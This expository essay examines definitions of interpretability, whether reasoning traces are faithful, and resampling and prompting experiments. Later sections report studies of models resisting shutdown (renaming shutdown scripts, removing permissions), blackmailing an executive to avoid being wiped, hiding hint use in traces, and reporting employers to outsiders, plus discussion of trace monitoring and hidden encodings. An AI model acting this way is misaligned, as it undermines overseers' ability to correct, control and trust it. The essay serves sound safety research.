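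### Which pairs match the way people use the word

The access and aim criteria together, which make up Google DeepMind's old "AND" definition, come closest to how people ordinarily use "mechanistic interpretability". They include circuits and exploratory probes but leave out the lie detector and the engineer with the cheaper chip. Adding the object and test criteria would make the term more precise but would exclude work that most people in the field accept. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

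Access to a model's internals is a poor guide to what counts as interpretability when the term isn't limited to the mechanistic kind. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), by Bereska and Gavves, includes behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and analyses how its outputs relate to its inputs. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, maps interpretability approaches by how well they scale and how faithful they are. She puts chain-of-thought monitoring, which scales easily but isn't guaranteed to be faithful, at one extreme and complete reverse-engineering at the other.

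Barez and colleagues estimated how often papers treat traces as explanations. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought or a similar term, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on traces reflecting the model's internal computation. That share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. Another 15.2% of all the papers presented traces to readers as explanations without depending on them in this way. The usage is clearly common, but the sample covers people who already work with reasoning traces, so it is weak evidence of what interpretability researchers would accept, and a language model made most of the classifications.

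The aim and object criteria together fit this wider usage best. They include circuits, trace reading and, at least in part, probes, and they exclude plain behavioural evaluations, which meet neither criterion. Their main fault is that they also exclude the one-line prompt change and older input-based methods such as LIME. The aim and test criteria together would include those, but would exclude most probing and every trace that someone has only read.

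No pair of criteria will fit usage exactly, because usage depends partly on who does the work. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that people now often class it as mechanistic, after researchers in that community took it up.

Barez and colleagues object to the wider usage. They reserve "interpretability" for the feasibility of getting faithful explanations, which identify the causally important factors in a model's decision and correctly describe how they relate. Their definition requires both object and test, and also requires the claim to be right. It doesn't require access as such, so a trace could qualify, but only if someone had checked it well enough. Many of the papers they surveyed treat an unchecked trace as an explanation.

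## Whether a reasoning trace is part of the computation or a description of it

Arguments about reading reasoning traces often treat two separate claims as one. The bottleneck claim is that a model has to pass any long step-by-step computation through the words it writes, so the trace is part of how it reaches its answer. The plain-meaning claim is that the words play the role a reader would expect from their ordinary meaning.

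A reasoning trace can be part of a model's computation without accurately describing it, or the reverse. Suppose a model multiplying 47 by 36 writes down 282, which is 47 times 6, and uses the number in a later step. If training had led it to write "lantern" whenever it needed to store 282, the word would be just as much a part of the computation, but a reader wouldn't know what it meant. A model could also answer in a single pass and then accurately describe how it had done so, though the description would have played no part in producing the answer. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was inaccurate and also played no part in producing its answer.

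### How much a model can compute between words

The bottleneck claim rests on the design of transformers, in which information can get from the late layers back to the early ones only as text. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind quantify the claim in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a word in its trace. Only steps that have to happen one after another count. A transformer does a vast number of operations in parallel, but this helps little when each step of a task needs the result of the previous one.

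Counting layers would be a crude way to measure this, because some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah use circuit depth instead, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The depth of a network *f* is then

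Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path through *C*,

where the size of *C* may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

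- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The bound is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

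Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah treat all of a language model's input and output tokens as interpretable, including those in the trace, so their count of sequential steps restarts at each token. They calculated by hand an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Both figures are for the longest text the model accepts, but length makes little difference. The formula for the 1B model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 8 steps. These bounds are far above the roughly 100 sequential steps per token that Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated for a 50-layer model, because the bounds count individual additions and multiplications.

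In some experimental designs, the model thinks in vectors instead of words, feeding its final activations back into its first layer without choosing a token. If nobody can read these vectors, the thinking steps form one long opaque computation. For a transformer with *L* layers and activations of size *D*, the ordinary bound grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), and with vector thoughts this is multiplied by the number of thoughts. A thousand of them would raise the 1B model's bound from 4,490 to roughly 4.5 million. If the model could also store activations in a memory that lasted from one query to the next, these quantities would set no limit.

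The bottleneck claim holds for ordinary transformers on tasks that need enough serial steps, but it is harder to apply to a particular trace. The bounds are limits on what the architecture allows, and a trained model probably uses its layers much less efficiently than an ideal circuit would. Usually, no one knows how many serial steps a real task requires either. Complexity theorists have good reasons to think shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems as the problems get larger, but we can't tell from this whether a specific piece of scheming would fit into 4,490 operations.

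### Two tests for an interpretable state

The depth calculation also assumes that the words in a trace are interpretable. If they weren't, an ordinary reasoning model would have the same enormous opaque depth as one that reasons in vectors. Because the calculation assumes something close to the plain-meaning claim, its result can't be evidence for that claim. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah acknowledge this, writing that there is "not yet a precise technical definition of interpretability" they could use. They say that choosing which states qualify will take judgement, and they suggest two tests.

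One test is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the trace alone. Researchers can set up a case where they already know a fact about the computation, such as whether someone altered the prompt, and check whether a reader can recover it from the trace. A harder test is to search for questions that the reader gets wrong. Researchers then need to confirm that the trace contained the answer, since otherwise the mistake doesn't show that the reader misread the trace.

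The other test is which training pressures shaped the state. If developers trained it directly to imitate human writing, or to look good to people, it probably carries its information in the ordinary meanings of words. Other pressures weaken this inference. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah therefore rank the traces of models trained only on text and human feedback as more interpretable than those of reasoning models, because reinforcement learning also rewards a trace for being useful in solving problems. They think this pressure is still weak compared with pretraining, but that it might not stay so. Ordinary activations, which interpretability researchers have traditionally studied, rank last. Their low rank is a good reason to study them, but it makes the term "interpretability" confusing.

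This view is in tension with the warning by Korbak and colleagues that rewarding traces for looking good may make them reflect less of how the model reached its decision. The two views are compatible if the training test is only about whether people can understand the text, because a trace polished for human approval may be very easy to understand and still leave out what mattered to the decision.

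When training doesn't settle the question, researchers can paraphrase the trace and check whether the model still performs as well. If the model was relying on something other than the plain meaning, such as a code hidden in the choice of words, paraphrasing should remove it and performance should drop. Unfamiliar wording can lower performance even when there is no hidden code, so one version of this experiment first trains the model briefly on paraphrased traces.

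Even a state that passes every test shows the computation at only one moment. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah give the example of a text diffusion model, which writes a whole draft at once and then revises it repeatedly. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a reader can understand both without knowing why the answer changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the traces of today's language models to explain such changes better, because the models learned to write them from human reasoning that usually included the reasons.

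### Text as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens are best understood as the state of a computation, stored outside the model between one pass and the next, rather than as a narrative of the model's thinking. In their view, people make two mistakes about traces. They assume a trace is complete, when it needs to hold only what the next pass will use. They also assume its words have the same meaning in the computation as they do for a reader, when the model may rely on its own encoding and the English may be incidental.

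Barez and colleagues, in their critique of reasoning traces as explanations, review some experiments in which the English was clearly incidental to the computation. Pfau and colleagues found that rows of meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had failed without them, particularly after training that taught them to use the filler. In another study, models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. But these models were specially trained. When Wei and colleagues had ordinary models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it didn't help. The experiments show that tokens can contribute to a computation without meaning anything to a reader, but not how often this happens in a normal trace.

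A trace's legibility doesn't show whether it is part of the computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 according to whether the user could follow the reasoning without help. They say that a trace can be legible even if its reasoning is confused or has no bearing on the final answer.

### What a faithful trace would need, and how many papers assume one

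Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a trace to be a faithful explanation. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, not on an unstated motive. The trace must be complete, including every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. It should also be sound, meaning it follows the standards of good reasoning.

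Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness, because a trace that accurately reported an unsound argument would still be faithful to it. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by saying the condition isn't strict, but they then call all four conditions necessary.

The failures they collect vary widely in how hard they are to catch. In one example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. A careful reader can see that the model must have corrected the mistake outside the text. An unmentioned hint is harder to catch, because someone has to compare answers with and without it. An unstated shortcut, like Haiku's in addition, can leave the trace coherent, and then only access to the model's internals will reveal it. Barez and colleagues regard traces of this last sort as incomplete rather than false, and as still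 useful once someone has validated them.

Their survey used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers by whether they depended on faithful traces. The test was what would fail in a paper if someone proved that traces don't reflect the model's computation. By this test, 21.7% of the papers depended on faithful traces, including 18.6% that relied on them for their method, for instance to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1% that relied on them for safety or to justify deployment. The proportion didn't fall over the period, even as more warnings were published.

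The 21.7% may well be too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels were within one level of each other, on a five-level scale, for 80% of the papers, but GPT-4o put 10 papers in the dependent group that the researcher did not. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in that group, the same share as in the full set, the researcher disagreed with nearly half of those labels. Most of the disputed papers used traces inside a method without claiming that the traces explained anything, so some may have depended on faithful traces without saying so.

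An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the total at 244 of 1,000. The total barely changed between versions, but the share for autonomous systems went from 17 of 27 papers to 14 of 37, so the results for individual fields are not very reliable.

Barez and colleagues also ran the reverse count, checking what role traces played in 276 papers that made interpretability a central goal. Traces were absent from 60% of these papers, a component of the proposed method in 29%, and the means of interpretation in 7%. This count is better evidence about interpretability research than the main survey, and it suggests that treating traces as explanations is an established minority practice in the field.

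### Finding the steps that mattered

If a trace could be taken at face value, a reader ought to be able to pick out the steps that decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this from the text. They first needed a measure of importance that didn't involve reading. They gave 180 maths problems to small open models from the Qwen3 family, divided each written solution at its paragraph breaks, and had the model continue from each break 50 times. The share of continuations that ended in the original final answer is the value of that point, *V*(*s*). The importance of a step *a* is its advantage,

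*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value once the model has written the step. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% confident that it had changed the value by more than 0.1 in either direction.

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning trace contained two sentences about a possible error. The first, about the problem's setup, did not change the model's likely answer. The second, about the coordinates of point A, led to the discovery of a wrong sign and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A reader would have little reason to think one sentence more important than the other.

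Du and colleagues then had language models rate how consequential each step was. Fewer than 2% of steps in their main test set were consequential, so they scored the models on how well they ranked those steps above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the importance measurements are noisy, so the researchers estimated a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the other half. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, about half of the ceiling of roughly 0.6. On solutions that ended in the right answer, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64.

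The difference is partly because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. The worse results for correct solutions are disappointing, because that is where a reader would hope to identify the step at which the model found how to solve the problem.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. The readers were language models, and most of the solutions they read came from a model with 1.7 billion weights and its long reasoning mode switched off. People reading the traces of a much larger model might do better or worse. Importance is also different from meaning. Du and colleagues point out that a strong model working through a logical expression may get it right from any point, in which case no step has any advantage, even though the answer logically requires each one. Those steps might still mean exactly what they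 appear to mean. The experiment is good evidence that readers can't tell which steps were decisive, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand the steps.

The same property of the measure affects another of the paper's conclusions. With reasoning mode on, the share of solutions in which the model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the value of the first step includes the reasoning the model has yet to write. A model that always solves a problem by writing out its reasoning would have a high value at the start, even if it could not answer correctly straight away.

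In a smaller test of moral judgement, the researchers showed a Qwen3 model 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue raised the share of cases in which the model gave the suggested verdict from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with any step that made much difference to the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. Some traces may have mentioned the cue, but a trace can acknowledge a hint even if the rest of its reasoning had little effect on the verdict.

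### Comparing what the trace states with what the internals indicate

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the plain-meaning claim more directly by comparing traces with evidence from the models' internals. They used three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, each with 8 or 9 billion weights. For each of three tasks, they picked a strategy and checked whether the trace and a probe on the activations each indicated that the model had used it.

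| Task | Strategy | What the probe detects | Commonest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question in two steps, e.g. who is the mother of someone's spouse | Identifying the person who links the steps | The linking person's name | The trace names the person but the probe does not find the name (32–54% of cases) |
| Multiple-choice question with a misleading hint | Using the hint | Whether the hint shifted the answer | The trace omits a hint that the probe indicates the model used (10–30%) |
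| Multiplying two-digit numbers | Adding the partial products written in the trace | Whether the sum depends on those products | In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the trace adds up but the probe indicates that the model recalled the answer (24% and 16%) |

Agreement between trace and probe ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect. The score averages how well the two match when the probe detects the strategy and how well they match when it doesn't. Simple percentages would have been misleading. For Qwen3 on the hint task, trace and probe agreed 81% of the time but scored 0.586, because nearly all the agreement came from cases where neither gave any sign of the hint.

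The multiplication task has the most convincing design. To train the probe, Hong and colleagues changed one of the partial products after the model had written it and checked what sum the model wrote next. For 47 × 36, they might change 282 to 285 after the model had written 282 and 1,410. If the model then wrote 1,695, it was adding the numbers on the page. If it wrote 1,692, the correct product, it was getting the answer some other way, not from its written working. The 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 was better at multiplication than the 8-billion version and followed the altered number less often, in 46% of cases compared with 66%. This fits the bottleneck claim, under which a model should depend less on its trace as the task gets easier for it.

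Some of the other mismatches are less damning. Llama 3.1 mostly erred the other way on multiplication. The probe indicated that it had used its partial products but added them up wrongly. The researchers counted this as a trace that didn't reflect the strategy, but a model that shows its working and makes a mistake in the addition hasn't misdescribed what it did.

Hong and colleagues conclude that, on the two-step questions, models often name a linking person they haven't recalled internally. This is hard to take literally, since a model has to compute a name somewhere to write it. Their probe covered only two places, both before the name appeared, so it may have missed the name.

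The probes were also wrong on 9% to 17% of held-out examples. On multiplication, a second method, based on the model's attention, agreed with the corruption test in only 65% to 78% of cases. Some of the apparent gap between traces and internals must therefore be measurement error. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful model might not score 1.

Without reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 acknowledged an influential hint in only 23% to 29% of cases. When Qwen3 wrote a full reasoning trace, the trace and answer together acknowledged the hint more than 90% of the time, although the answer alone did so in only 24% to 41% of cases. Yet Qwen3's overall score fell to 0.352, mainly because its trace also discussed the hint in many cases where the probe found no influence. The judge counted a hint as acknowledged even if the model considered and rejected it, as a careful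 reasoner surely should.

Hong and colleagues also trained the models to make their traces and internals agree, which happened in two ways. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mostly changed what it wrote and stopped naming linking people that the probe couldn't find. On multiplication, the models changed how they calculated and began to use written working that had mostly not affected the output before. Among the examples where trace and probe had come to agree more closely, altering a partial product changed the output in 72% of cases, up from 29%. Developers can therefore influence whether a trace is part of the computation, and the answer can differ between two versions of the same model.

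### Informative without being complete

A common reply is that this standard is too high. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that readers can't take everything in a trace at face value. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, asks instead whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that strain its memory or require planning, rather than as the model's account of itself.

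To test this, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise have answered. METR found that when a model needed a trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. But a model can act on a simple hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. Many of the best-known demonstrations of unfaithful traces used such hints, so they tested the cases where the bottleneck claim gives the least reason to expect an informative trace.

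Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint-based tests confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread across many components, and putting it into prose inevitably leaves things out. They re-examined traces that a hint test had labelled unfaithful and found that many of them, more than half in some models, counted as faithful by other measures. The disagreement is then partly about which measure is right. If a trace omits the reason the model chose its answer, and a hint often is that reason, calling the trace merely incomplete seems generous.

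Similar objections to tests that edit the trace existed by 2024. Suppose an experimenter changes a line of a model's reasoning to "A week has eight days, so two weeks have sixteen", and the model still answers 14. By the usual standard, its trace is unfaithful because the answer didn't follow from it. But the model never wrote that line, and it would be strange to want it to repeat an error it could recognise. On an easy question, a trace can also be accurate without influencing the answer, if both come from the same calculation inside the model. Barez and colleagues accept a version of the objection to editing, noting that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would have produced, so the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

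Experiments on internals have a similar problem when a network compensates for a disabled part. Interpretability researchers generally treat this as a problem they can work around, and it would be inconsistent to treat it as disqualifying only for experiments on text.

Barez and colleagues resist comparing models with people, who also give poor accounts of their own reasons. They argue that investigators can often check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users of traces frequently check nothing. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to produce clean traces while it does something else. These are good reasons to check traces, but neither implies that an unchecked trace is worthless.

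### When reading is enough

The bottleneck claim makes it hard to exclude traces from interpretability on the grounds that they are only output. A token in the middle of a trace is the output of one pass and an input to the next, much as the activations of layer 12 are the output of that layer and an input to layer 13. If the model's answer depended on the token, an account of how the model reached that answer is incomplete without it. Someone could still follow Ayonrinde and Jaburi in reserving "mechanistic" for explanations of the network alone. But the trace is a legitimate object of study for anyone who wants to explain the whole process, even if its words turn out to mean something unexpected.

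Whether reading the trace is enough depends on the plain-meaning claim and on what the reader wants to know. A monitor looking for a plan to cheat needs the plan to appear in recognisable words, but the trace can leave out much else. If no plan appears, the reader learns much less, especially when the model could have done the task without writing. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug needs the trace to include the reasons that determined the recommendation. A clear trace doesn't guarantee that it includes them, and the results on maths solutions suggest that studying it more closely wouldn't necessarily help.

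She would have to check the trace against something else, such as the model's answers to altered versions of the case. Researchers who train a probe have to do the same before they can claim that the model uses the information the probe finds. Traces are easier to misread than activations because they already look like explanations. This is a reason to require evidence for an interpretation of a trace, as the field already does for a feature or a probe, but not a reason to count only work on internals as interpretability.

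## Prompting, prefilling and resampling as experiments on a model

An investigator who suspects that a piece of text caused a model's behaviour can change the text and run the model again. She can reword the prompt or prefill part of the reply. She can also resample, as Du and colleagues did, by having the model continue many times from the same point in its trace. Her explanation implies what should happen to the behaviour, so a different result would be evidence against it. She doesn't need access to the model's activations, but she does need many runs because the software picks each token partly at random.

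### Why Gemini avoided a shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had models from several companies solve simple maths problems one at a time. After three problems, the model received a warning that requesting another would shut down the computer. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that, when instructed to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's Codex-mini resisted in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models all complied. Without that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted too.

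One possible reason was a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team built a similar environment, in which the model had to call a command repeatedly to get problems and then submit all its answers together. On the third call, a message warned that the next call would shut the machine down. If the model made that call, it could not submit anything.

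The team counted the model as complying only if it made the call straight away, a much stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. It mostly tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the scripts. When the team told the model in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, the compliance rate rose to 84%. In some of the remaining runs, the model tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

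The researchers then read the traces and found that whenever the model failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task, or at least not lose its progress. It often also expressed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A language model classified the traces and found such doubt in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the advance instruction and 89% of those with it. The team hypothesized that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and was uncertain which took priority.

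A trace can misstate the reason for a decision, so the team tested the hypothesis by rewriting the user's message to rank shutdown above every other instruction. It then raised the stakes by adding that a newer model would replace Gemini. As a control, it restored the original wording but scheduled the shutdown for after the model had submitted its answers, so that the shutdown didn't conflict with the task.

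| Condition | Share of 1,000 runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown ranked above every other instruction | 100% |
| The same ranking, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Original wording, with shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

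The rewritten message both ranked the instructions and told the model to keep calling the command. The second change was added because Gemini sometimes made no call, apparently treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict standard counted those runs as failures. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, credits the improvement to telling the models how to shut down, while Google DeepMind credits the ranking. Testing the two changes separately would have shown how much each contributed. The control doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the conflict between instructions mattered.

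Palisade later ran its own tests with clearer instructions, on 13 models. By Thorstad's account, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nothing told them to allow the shutdown. An instruction to allow it reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Ranking the instructions made by far the largest difference to Grok 4 too, as Google DeepMind's explanation predicts, but it didn't remove the behaviour completely. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar pattern with a model controlling a robot, where explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

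BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs in Palisade's environment, and in none of 100 runs with wording like Google DeepMind's. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a test of this size could easily miss a rate as low as the one that remained in Grok 4. BlueDot also notes that models in Palisade's study resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This counts somewhat against unclear priorities as the explanation, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

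### Estimating the effect of one sentence

Changing a prompt tests the effect of something the model read. Resampling can test the effect of something the model wrote. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to 20 traces that a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek had written for 10 hard maths problems, half of them ending in the wrong answer. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote something else in its place. Sometimes the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, so they discarded those cases. The importance of the sentence is then

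importance = Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer *a*, *q*(*a*) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all the answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no need for a zero in front, so the answer is 19. Suppose that 80 of the 100 continuations with a certain sentence end in 19 and the other 20 end in 20. Without it, the model writes something with a different meaning in 60 continuations, and 18 of these end in 19 and 42 in 20. The importance is

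0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ −0.29 + 0.88 ≈ 0.58.

Suppose the other 40 continuations restated the original sentence and 32 of them reached 19, the same rate as before. If the researchers had kept them, each of the two answers would have appeared 50% of the time, and the importance would have dropped to about 0.22. The sentence would have looked less important only because the model tended to write it anyway.

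These figures are invented, but the model did begin by favouring 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed this because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Across the 20 traces, the older method rated calculations most important. Resampling gave higher ratings to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step, probably because a model that has settled on a plan will usually do the calculations it requires.

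Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses a sentence's importance when several sentences would each be enough to produce the answer, because removing any one of them changes nothing. The measure also takes a lot of compute, since the traces averaged 144 sentences and testing every sentence would take about 14,000 continuations per trace.

### Blackmail, hints and job applications

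A model can also bring back the idea in a deleted sentence a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the trace. They call the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's importance using only the continuations in which the idea never returns.

In a scenario that Anthropic researchers designed, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Four open-weight models sometimes blackmailed him after writing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences had the lowest resilience of any kind, disappearing after about one to four resampling attempts, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail.

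This is good evidence that the models didn't need to write about survival to commit blackmail, but weaker evidence about whether a motive to survive was involved. The prompt still contained the emails about the wipe, along with an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If these produced a motive in the model's activations, that motive would have been there in every continuation, whatever the model wrote in its trace. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and accept that their measures could miss a difference between what a model writes and what it represents internally.

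They also tested whether it matters who writes a replacement sentence. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical objection, some written by hand and others picked from what the model itself generated at that point in the trace. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail the executive. The model's own sentences had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Part of the reason is that the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of its own. Studies that edit traces by hand and find little effect may therefore underestimate how much the trace matters.

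Transplanting text from one run into another can help explain how a hint changes an answer without being mentioned in the trace. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made that wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt with no hint, and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The hinted answer became more common as they added sentences, usually by small steps. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices along the way. If the model had instead reasoned normally and replaced its answer at the last moment, the pasted reasoning should have made little difference.

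However, they had selected these traces for ending in the hinted answer, and a trace that reached the same answer by chance would probably also have made the model more likely to give it. A better sign that the hint changed the reasoning is that the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present, which suggests that it backtracked less.

In another experiment, a small Qwen3 model decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical apart from the name. Traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such cases. By resampling from each sentence and grouping similar sentences, the researchers found which considerations affected the decision. For example, describing the applicant as overqualified made an interview less likely. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White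 man. A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions to which kinds of sentence appeared, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The bias was therefore partly visible across many traces, but a reader of any single trace would have seen only ordinary remarks about an applicant.

### When a rate becomes an explanation

Palisade found in a behavioural evaluation that o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. That rate doesn't show whether o3 had a drive to survive, was trying to finish the maths, or took the shutdown for a puzzle. An explanation has to identify what would change the rate and why. Google DeepMind's explanation did both, and its account of why led to a further prediction that moving the shutdown to the end would remove the resistance even with the original wording. Someone who had only found by trial and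 error that a certain prompt worked would have had no reason to expect this.

Palisade Research's fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, makes a similar criticism of the organisation's own field. It describes most behavioural research as "existence proofs" that a model can act in a certain way, from which researchers learn less than they would like about when and why it does. Palisade now plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically, and to study model internals where it has access.

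Automated tools such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, already vary situations on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and a language model called the auditor plays it out with the model under test, inventing the user's messages and the results of any tools. Another language model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. Anthropic tried 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, and each model under test received 2,775 scores.

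These scores are a form of evaluation, mainly useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that a model's average score depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". If half the scenarios gave a model no opportunity to deceive anyone, dropping that half would roughly double its deception score without any change in the model.

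The researchers also used Petri to investigate why models sometimes reported their fictional employers to outsiders for wrongdoing, a behavior they had noticed while reading transcripts. They varied each of four possible influences under controlled conditions. Models reported their employers more often when they were acting independently than when they had a user to report to, and more often when the company's leaders were implicated. Suspicious remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" had a measurable effect on only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some models still raised the alarm, though less often, when the secret was that the company was dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models were partly playing a role in what looked to them like a story. They might also have misjudged the situation, and the water scenario doesn't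 show which explanation is right.

A researcher can also have Petri prefill text. In one experiment, the auditor asked a model a true-or-false logic question, altered the model's reasoning to support the opposite answer, and prefilled the altered version so the model only had to give the answer. Models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easier questions. Perhaps they don't normally rely on their reasoning for easy questions, or perhaps they rely on it unless it contains an obvious mistake.

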